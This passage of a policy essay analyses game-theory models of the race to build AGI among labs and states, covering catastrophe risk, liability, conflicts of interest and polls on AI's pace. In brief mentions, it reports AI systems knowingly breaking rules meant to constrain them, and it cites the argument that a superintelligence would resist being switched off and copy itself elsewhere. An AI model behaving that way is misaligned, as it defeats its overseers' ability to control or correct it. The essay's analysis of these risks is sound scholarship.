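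When each lab decides for itself, takeoff lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' combined value, it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. Such a rule would nearly halt capability research. A milder rule that could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

Two forces make the labs go faster than the rule would allow. The hazard externality means that each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and each lab also hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan removes these forces one at a time:

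| What the labs take into account | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the danger they add, and a prize that favours speed | 50% | 75% |
| All of the danger they add, and a prize that favours speed | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the danger they add, and a prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 12% |
| The common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs first have to count all the danger they add, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of danger strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

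Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not from evidence about real labs. He also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest just strong enough to produce that result. Impatience and the uncounted danger supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed for such a fast race, so the contest had to supply the rest. Gan acknowledges that this part of the result follows largely from the target he chose. He has shown that if labs do race this fast despite a danger this great, impatience and shared risk are not enough to explain it.

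The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. The labs also have less reason to want a common rule. Gan's payoff formula implies that such a rule would make each lab worth more than three times as much when the chance is 75%, but only about a fifth more when it is 25%. That smaller gain may not make up for intrusive inspections or for the income that faster progress would bring from customers, which Gan leaves out.

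Gan's method fails below a chance of about 12%, because the labs would use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest. He cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed, for which he would expect a higher figure. The method also fails if takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months.

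In this model, if a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. But the labs choose their speed once and cannot react to each other during the race, so the model leaves out any further restraint that one lab's example might lead to later.

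### What the models take for granted

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions all but guarantee that the race is a trap. In their model, a safe AI is worth the same whenever it arrives, so the teams lose nothing by delay. If they all become equally careful, their chances of winning stay the same and the AI is safer. A Deadlock is therefore impossible. Gan's labs do lose something by waiting, but he sets the loss at only 3% a year.

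A Deadlock can arise more easily in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the two firms earn more when both advance. When the risk is low enough, firms that are level with each other expect a higher payoff from racing indefinitely than from keeping pace with safety research. At a moderate level of risk, the same firms can be trapped. A race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

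The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published a model of two countries that supports the same point. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that countries are likely to race when the advantage of being first is greater than the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore only one of the possible results, despite the report's title.

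*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, shows that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on values that nobody has measured. It describes two sides that can each build a superintelligence or hold back. A side that knew the other would hold back would do the same only if the chance of catastrophe were high enough. That chance has to exceed 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below these levels the game is usually a prisoner's dilemma, but it can be a Deadlock if the chance of catastrophe is very low and the gain from victory is larger than the loss from defeat.

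According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. That estimate fits a trust game if they think a catastrophe would be much worse than victory would be good, and a prisoner's dilemma if they think the two are about equal in size. The models show that sensible people could end up in a race none of them wants, but they don't establish that this has happened to the leaders of today's labs.

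## The view that racers misjudge their own interests

A lab that has misjudged its interests would slow down, or at least want a rule that applied to every lab, if it had accurate beliefs. It might be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is, how much it would lose in one, what it would gain by winning, or whether its rivals intend to race. This differs from a trapped lab, which understands its position and races anyway, so telling it more about the danger would not change its behavior.

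### Nothing to win

Tegmark's "suicide race" is the simplest version of this view. If the first AGI escapes control, the country that built it loses as much as the one that came second. The race then differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a country that raced alone would ruin itself instead of doing well.

Tegmark's argument is very strong if the first AGI is certain to escape control, but much weaker if there is some chance that it won't. If a country's rival is sure to go ahead, even a 10% chance of controlling AGI is a reason to get there first, because, as in Tan's model, the country faces the same catastrophe whether it leads or follows. But a country that could prevent the race would be foolish to accept a 90% chance of catastrophe for a small chance of victory. Tegmark therefore has a good argument against starting a suicide race, but it doesn't show that a country would help by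 quitting while its rival continues.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* without estimating how likely loss of control is. They start with two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, then ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

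War is one likely consequence. The advantage would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing and it would not need to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but the power use and supply chains would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but they would have to be so close behind that the United States had no lead to use for safety work.

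The same assumptions make loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the country that built it. And its advantage would be decisive only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to protect democracy might stop being a democracy itself.

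Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

Their argument addresses people who expect military dominance, and it has little force against a company that wants profits or a state that wants a modest lead. They also give an example in which a well-informed state races. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with a result it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, which is a mistake only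 if one of those figures is wrong. If inspections reduced the 20% to below 10%, it would choose not to build.

The danger to democracy is also a doubtful example of racers harming themselves. Citizens would lose their freedom, but the leaders who controlled the superintelligence might see their new power as a reward.

Governments may also be less well informed than the argument assumes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Such policymakers would underestimate the risk of losing control, but they would also be less likely to start a war over a rival's AI programme. This could change if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

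### Correcting the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The winner might need a lead of many generations of AI, and rivals could prevent that by sabotaging its data centres or stealing its models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined and well-resourced state. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the leader might gain a large enough lead, but would also be more likely to lose control of the AI.

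They also think that supporters of racing understate the danger by treating it mainly as a technical problem. Making AI do what its developers intend would help keep it from seizing power for its own goals. But people could still misuse obedient AI, states could still go to war to prevent a rival from getting it, and society could still break down under repeated disruption or gradually hand control to machines. Laws and treaties could reduce these risks, but they take time. Racing also makes the technical problem harder, since researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI if development goes twice as fast.

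Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then revise the numbers in three steps. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| One side's payoff | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks corrected | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With the winner's advantage also corrected | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
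| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas, so recognising the risks makes the race look worse but gives neither side a reason to leave it. In the third row, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A state that had corrected both errors would therefore lose nothing by racing and might gain. Only the last row is a trust game, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in three. But this result depends on cooperation bringing large benefits, and people who favour racing often do so because they doubt that cooperation would work.

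A state could also be wrong to think its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, because the two governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between the leading labs and countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government that races because it is certain its rival is racing may cause that rival to start.

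### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a state must fear losing control before it would pause. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
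- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states and can be greater than the value of victory.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is greater when the more capable state is less certain to win.

If a state pauses and still wins, its superintelligence has no chance of escaping control. A state that races is more likely to win, but its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control. Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%. When C is 1, its expected payoff from racing is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57, so it races. When C is 5, that payoff falls to about 0.08, so it would rather pause.

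If r is the risk from racing, a state that is level with its rival should pause beside a pausing rival when

C > W(1 − e^(−r/σ)) / 2r − 1

and beside a racing rival when

C > (1 − r)W(e^(r/σ) − 1) / 2r − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, r = 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
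| A smaller prize for winning: W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More technological uncertainty: σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A smaller risk from racing: r = 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". Both states race in the world of Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. The world of Trust lies between the two thresholds, and there each state will pause if it expects the other to.

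The world of Subversion appears only when one state is well ahead. In one example, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With the conditions in the first row and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The other state races because cutting safety raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Correct beliefs about the danger can therefore lead one state to pause while the other still races.

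When W is 1, a C of 8.9 means that losing control is almost nine times as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it. A government that expects loss of control to cause human extinction might well put C higher, while one that expects a serious but limited disaster might not. Roussel and colleagues admit that room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but they hope it will grow because fear of AI is rising. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments have since founded. But public concern does not necessarily change a government's priorities. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration is determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race.

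The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues say forecasts of human extinction often centre on about 5%, and they choose a higher figure to include other disasters, such as permanent loss of control. Their model also leaves out any loss from delay, so in it both states always do better if both pause than if both race. This means the model can't be used to test whether racing might serve both states well, though it can show when a state would be wrong to race.

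### When a profitable race becomes too dangerous

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a reason to welcome a race because both earn more when both advance. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm can go, and danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research.

Suppose a racing firm's progress raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety research moves at half the speed of racing, and the danger is the same no matter how far AI gets ahead of that research. The firms' profits each grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. When both race, they therefore gain five percentage points a year, and they will race if the annual danger is less than 5%.

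If the danger is between 5% and 10%, both firms would do better by pacing together, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. A firm that slowed down beside such a rival would lose ten points of growth a year, because its own progress would add 10% instead of 20%. Above 10%, avoiding the danger is worth that loss, and a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival did not. So a firm that puts the danger at 4% when it is really 12% is making the mistake this view describes. If the danger is really 7%, correcting the firm's estimate makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

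A leading firm whose AI is already far ahead of safety research will keep racing even when the danger is high. Its AI would remain dangerous during a pause, and a long wait for safety research to catch up would sacrifice too much growth. The same firm would have paced its development if it had started from a safer position.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in the middle range of danger. In the example, a firm that races secretly for a year before releasing its AI gains a lead equal to half a year of racing, which its rival can't undo by racing afterwards. If the firms discount future profits by 15% a year, they can sustain pacing at a danger of 5.5% only if neither can hide its progress for more than about a year. At a danger of 7%, they could tolerate more than four years of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the time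 that progress stays hidden. This would not help at dangers below 5%, where the firms don't want to pace.

### Why informed people might keep making the mistake

Correct beliefs end a race only if the racers have enough to lose. In the earlier two-lab example, if decision-makers learned that L, their own further loss in a catastrophe, was 100 rather than 20, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a Deadlock. They would have a new reason to support a common rule, but not to slow down alone.

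It is also hard to explain why people who have studied AI risk for years would still misjudge it. In surveys cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 10% likely. Amodei's and Musk's reported estimates are also 10% or more, so they do not seem unusually optimistic about AI in general. If they are overconfident, it is more likely about their own companies. Better information about the average danger would do little to correct that belief, and might even lead them to go faster, as Tan's saviour premium implies.

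Racers could underestimate the danger even if nobody were biased. If many people estimate it honestly, some will guess too high and some too low. If those with high estimates then stay out of the industry and those with low estimates start companies, the racers will tend to be people who guessed too low. Something similar happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

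Self-interest may make the error worse, as Tegmark suspected, since someone whose fortune depends on AI has a strong motive to believe the risk is manageable. But some people may have joined AI companies because they already believed this. To tell which came first, one would need to know what they believed before they had anything to gain.

The idea of a simple mistake fits governments better. Officials have many other concerns and no experience of superintelligence, and some may believe that they could just switch it off. Rendall and colleagues think this is a fallacy, because a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent this and could copy itself elsewhere. They also warn that early success in controlling AI could make people complacent. Correcting only some of a government's beliefs could be dangerous, because a government that learned that superintelligence might bring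 military dominance, but not that it might be uncontrollable, would have more reason to race.

Some of what critics call misjudgement is honest disagreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard it is to make AGI safe until sufficiently capable systems exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a firm should race or pace can depend on whether the danger is 4% or 11%, and nobody can yet measure the danger that precisely. Critics can fairly fault racers for treating the risk as known to be small, but not for failing to know its exact size. This disagreement should narrow as evidence accumulates. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. If racers have misjudged their interests mainly because they lacked evidence, such incidents should make them more willing to slow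 down.

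## The view that some gain from the race and others bear the risk

A founder who understands the danger of AI may still expect to profit from racing, and may be right. In that case, the race continues because the people who choose its speed receive much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk. This was the Deadlock in the two-lab example, where racing benefited both labs and harmed outsiders.

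### Early gains for a few people

A lab doesn't have to build AGI to make its owners rich. Investors value shares by what they expect AI to earn, so founders and early backers can profit years before anyone knows whether the technology is safe. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, says in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that firms' pitch to investors centers on the claim that AGI is months or weeks away. The sums that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to raise from share listings are also forecasts.

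Suppose that racing raises the value of an investor's shares from 10 to 30 within three years, but adds a 10% chance of a disaster in the tenth year that would make the shares worthless. An investor who sells in the fourth year keeps the profit and passes the risk to the buyer. A well-informed buyer would pay about 27 instead of 30. But that discount covers only the harm to the company, because buyers have no reason to pay even less if the disaster would also ruin people who own no shares.

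Employees with share options have a further reason to like risk. Suppose an option lets an engineer buy a share for 100. A cautious plan would make the share worth 110, so the option would be worth 10. A risky plan has an even chance of making the share worth 180 or 20, which is 100 on average. The option would be worth 80 if the risky plan succeeded and nothing if it failed, which is 40 on average. The risky plan is therefore better for the engineer, although it is worse for the shareholders. Engineers may also care about things other than their options.

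Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *Artificial Power* that the spread of AI products also gives the companies and the people who run them power far beyond their money. Their AI Now report calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it wins them government support and makes demands for accountability look like threats to the national interest. Its examples include Stargate, a data-centre venture announced in January 2025 with a planned investment of $500 billion. AI Now expects the public to pay for part of the expansion through taxes and higher energy bills.

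Some of the gains go to people outside the AI industry, and companies within it have different interests in the race. In 2025, seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so many people with pensions had a small stake in the AI boom and would suffer if it collapsed. AI Now also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Oracle were deeply unhappy about limits on chip exports. The American government had justified these limits by the race with China, and they closed a large market to both companies, although the race helped other AI firms.

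### Losses larger than the firm

Company law generally limits shareholders' losses to the money they invested, and a court can't collect more from a company than the company owns. These limits matter a lot when a product could do more damage than its maker is worth.

Consider a lab with assets of 10. Its new model has a 90% chance of earning 20 and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs other people 500. If the lab had to pay for all the damage, it could expect

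0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 500 = −32

and it would keep the model back. But it can lose only the 10 that it owns, so it actually expects

0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 10 = 17

and it releases the model. If the accident happens, the victims receive 10 and bear the other 490 themselves. The lab would hold back only if it owned more than 180. A company with large businesses outside AI, such as Google, therefore has more reason to be careful than a start-up with the same technology.

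Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents. An insurer that had to cover the full 500 would charge at least 50, which is more than the model could earn, so the lab would have to make the model safer or give it up. But no insurer could pay for a disaster that wrecked the whole economy, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

Legislators can also limit a firm's liability to less than its assets are worth. AI Now describes SB 813, a bill that was gaining support in California in 2025, as a way for AI firms to certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to protect themselves from civil claims. In the example, complete protection would raise the lab's expected payoff only from 17 to 18, so an ordinary lawsuit would have done little to deter such a lab even without that protection.

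### Costs that fall on other people

When a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI, the AI company earns a fee and the haulage company saves the wages. Neither company's accounts record the drivers' lost income as a cost. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks going up and down the interstate day and night. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

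Many people share his expectation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,397 American adults, in which 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. The survey measured people's fears, not how many jobs AI has eliminated.

Job losses differ from a catastrophe because somebody else usually gains from them. If AI replaces truck drivers, cheaper haulage lowers the price of goods, and the total benefit could well exceed what the drivers lose. In principle, the winners could compensate the drivers and still be better off. The conflict arises because nothing obliges the winners to do so, and AI companies can set the pace of change without asking the drivers.

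Misuse also harms people who never bought the product. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer while the lab keeps the subscription fees. The lab may lose customers if the attack becomes public, but it won't bear most of the damage. Seventy-three percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

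People in other countries have even less influence, since they can't vote for the governments that oversee the labs. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% thought it would narrow it.

### Why sharing the danger is not enough

The main objection to seeing the race as a conflict of interest is that the racers would die in an extinction too. This has some force, because a founder can sell his shares before a bankruptcy but can't escape human extinction. It should therefore be easier to get founders to support rules to prevent extinction than rules to protect truck drivers.

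But two people can face the same death and disagree about whether to risk it. Let V be the value that a person places on life as it is now, and G the amount by which successful AI would improve it. If p is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking for that person when (1 − p)G is greater than pV, or

p < G / (G + V)

Suppose that a founder and a truck driver value their own lives equally, and both put V at 100. Success would make the founder rich, famous and powerful, which she values at 25. It would make the driver's life slightly more comfortable, which he values at 1. The founder should accept any risk below 20%, and the driver should refuse any risk above about 1%. If they agree that the risk is 10%, she will want to go ahead and he will want to stop, and neither will have made a mistake.

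Competition can give people like the founder more control over the race. In Polborn's 2025 model, it gives more control to the least cautious competitor. People who value the prize highly are also more likely to start an AI company.

The founder must also believe in the danger for it to restrain her. If she puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the driver puts it at 10%, their shared fate will do little to make them agree. The public is also divided. In a YouGov (2026) poll of Americans, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, while 50% disagreed.

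Sharing the danger also does not give the people racing to build AI and everyone else the same interests in milder outcomes, such as mass unemployment. If a few companies gain lasting power over everyone else, their founders will be among those who hold it.

### When labs agree with each other

An agreement to slow down would remove the labs' fear of one another but would not require them to consider anyone else. Suppose that in the two-lab example L, the labs' own further loss in a catastrophe, is 100, and a mild rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% and leaves the labs a total prize of 128.

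| Common rule | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to each lab | Payoff to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, so both race | 20% | 36 | −40 |
| Mild rule | 5% | 55.8 | 140 |
| Full pacing | 2% | 47 | 176 |

If the two labs write the rule, they will choose the mild one, which is best for them together but leaves out the outsiders' losses. Outsiders should still prefer it to no rule, because it gives them 180 more than the race does. Full pacing would add another 36 to their payoff and reduce the labs' combined payoff by 17.6. The common rule in Gan's model also leaves out outsiders' losses.

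A pact could also leave outsiders worse off than competition would. Rivals that agree to release fewer or weaker products can charge more for those they already sell. This is how a cartel works, and competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids it. A safety rule can have the same effect without a deal on prices. If every new model needed a test that cost a billion dollars, most newcomers could not afford to compete with the largest labs. The test might catch dangerous models while also protecting the established companies' profits.

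The terms of a pact between AI labs give some evidence of its purpose. A pact meant to prevent a catastrophe should restrict dangerous capabilities, leave prices alone and let newcomers join on the same terms. Outside inspectors should be able to check compliance, and a government should be able to tighten the pact against the labs' wishes. Labs that accept the limits on capabilities and leave prices alone, but reject equal terms for newcomers, inspection and government control, may still care about safety, but they are asking outsiders to trust them.

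Few people seem to trust companies on safety. Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants stricter regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely US voters in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 18% of Republicans, 9% of independents and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety."

However, not every agreement should be treated as a cartel. A lab that wanted to slow down for good reasons might be unable to do so alone, and fear of competition law could keep it from talking to its rivals. A public regulator could solve both problems by setting the limit itself, as long as the labs did not control the regulator.

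### What people say about the pace

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov and AP-NORC, whose poll the Los Angeles Times reported, all asked whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. YouGov surveyed 1,604 adult citizens (Weimer, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, 2026).

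| Poll | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | US adult citizens, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, reported October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Answers depend more on the wording when pollsters ask what should happen next. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. The question began with the statement that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place." With that introduction, 67% supported the pause and 16% opposed it.

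Support was lower when people had to weigh a pause against the benefits of AI. In September 2026, the polling company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France). Respondents could choose to pause further development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI was already advanced enough, or to continue work on more powerful models because of the large benefits they could bring. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), in Ukrainian, reports that between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause and between 31% and 40% chose to continue. The poll covers more of humanity than the American surveys do, but six rich Western countries can't represent all of it.

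Fast AI development is unpopular even when the poll question mentions its benefits. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which only 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even if that meant making mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, but it campaigns for such a policy, so its result deserves more caution.

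Survey answers about representation show the conflict of interest most clearly. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether "people or organizations that represent your interests" were leading AI development. Only 5% answered yes, 47% answered no and 46% said they did not know enough to judge. The share who answered no had risen ten points in a year. Enthusiasm in the survey also rose with income. In households earning more than $200,000, 52% of people were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning less than $50,000.

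Polls like these cannot establish what is in people's interests. Someone who wants slower development might be worse off if the slowdown delayed a drug he later needed. People outside the labs are also not united against them. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. Still, it is hard to describe the present speed as humanity's own choice when only a small minority of those polled say they want to go faster.

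### Whose dangers count

Some critics think that warnings about humanity's future hide the differences between those who gain from the race and those who bear the risk. They argue that if AI threatens everyone equally, nobody needs to ask who profits, and the people who understand the technology best can claim to protect us all. AI Now argues that those who warn most loudly about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says their warnings attract investors by making AI seem extraordinarily powerful, and also make it seem essential to reach AGI before China does. It also argues that concern about future catastrophes has often drawn governments' attention away from harms that companies are already causing.

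In a speech at the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, accepted that the threats to human existence were serious, but said that other harms could also feel existential to the people who suffered them. She then talked about people whom faulty or discriminatory AI systems had already hurt. AI Now wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents in whether schools use facial recognition on their children. Someone who talks only about the survival of the species can easily overlook both groups.

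Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, make a related criticism of AI safety research in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They point out that large companies were reportedly investing in this research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. They think technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because its dangers also depend on the institutions and people that use it. An obedient AI, for example, could still benefit its owner while harming other people. Lazar and Nelson want researchers to study AI systems as part of these wider social systems, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

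Mike Solana, a vice-president of the investment firm Founders Fund, rejects this broader idea of safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he argues that preventing the end of civilisation has nothing to do with whether an image generator shows a sufficiently diverse group of people. He is right that the two problems need different remedies, but somebody has to decide which gets money and attention first, and the companies that cause some of the harms have an interest in that decision.

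The critics are less convincing when they suggest that talk of extinction mainly serves the industry, because a warning can help a company raise money and still be true. In June 2025, AI Now also dismissed the models of the time as shallow, a judgement that later progress has made harder to defend. And the public still worries about ordinary harms. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 54% saw a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 33% for extinction.

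### A test from climate politics

Researchers have had the same argument about climate change for much longer. The usual explanation for weak climate policy is free riding: each country hopes to benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without paying for its own. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, examined this explanation using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. They found the evidence weak and concluded that conflict between winners and losers explains climate politics better. For example, a coal company may fight a carbon tax because the tax would cost it money, whatever other countries do.

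Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, write that Aklin and Mildenberger drew two predictions from the free-riding explanation: that governments will respond to each other's policies, and that they will do little unless a formal agreement limits free riding. If governments act without waiting for others, and their policies change when industries gain or lose power at home, distributive conflict is the more likely explanation.

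For AI, the same test would need a dated record of decisions by labs and governments, such as delaying a model, spending more on safety, relaxing a precaution or passing a law. The record would also need to include what rivals had done shortly before each decision and who stood to gain or lose from it. If labs are trapped, they should become more careful when a rival slows down or when they gain a comfortable lead. If they are in conflict with outsiders, such changes should matter less than a new investor, an approaching share sale or a threat of legal liability. The most useful cases would be those where competitive pressure fell but the profit from speed did not.

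Nvidia's conduct is a small example that fits the view of the race as a conflict over profits. The company opposed export limits that reduced its sales, rather than simply supporting whatever would help the United States win. It also promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should build its own systems, which would bring it new customers. But Nvidia sells chips to the competitors in the race, so it may not be typical of the labs.

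Europe is harder to interpret because its AI law fits either of two explanations. The European Union passed the broad law in 2024 without waiting for the United States or China. Dima (2026) notes in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the EU has few companies at the frontier, with France's Mistral as its main competitor. The EU may have regulated because the companies that would lose had little power there. Or it may have had little chance of winning the race and so gave up little by adopting rules alone, which even a competitor trapped in the race could do.

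A more general weakness of the test is that free riders sometimes take some action on their own. A country may cut some emissions because its citizens want cleaner air, and a lab may take some precautions because an accident would ruin it. Researchers would need to ask whether a competitor would do more if others joined in, not only whether it acts alone. The test is also hard to apply to AI labs because they keep many decisions secret, there are only a few of them, and their history is much shorter than that of climate policy.

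Public opinion is easier to study. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) used three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries to examine how conditional climate pledges affect opinion. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling some people that China had agreed to slow down and others that it had refused, then comparing their support for American limits. If support barely differed between the two groups, fear of China would not explain much of what voters want.

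Existing polls suggest that it would change for some people. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that the 1,741 registered voters it surveyed in February consistently preferred rules, even when these might lose the United States its lead. But in the Public First poll, almost half of 2024 Trump voters said that America should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 American adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A voter who holds both views has no part in the labs' decisions but has accepted one of the main reasons for racing.

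## Whether rival states share an interest they fail to reach

Many Americans want AI to slow down but also want the United States to stay ahead of China. How far they can have both depends on what the two governments want. If each government mainly wants to be safe from the other, both might gain by slowing down together and fail to do so only because neither trusts the other. But if each wants power over the other, they may have no shared interest in slowing down.

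### How fear alone can start a race

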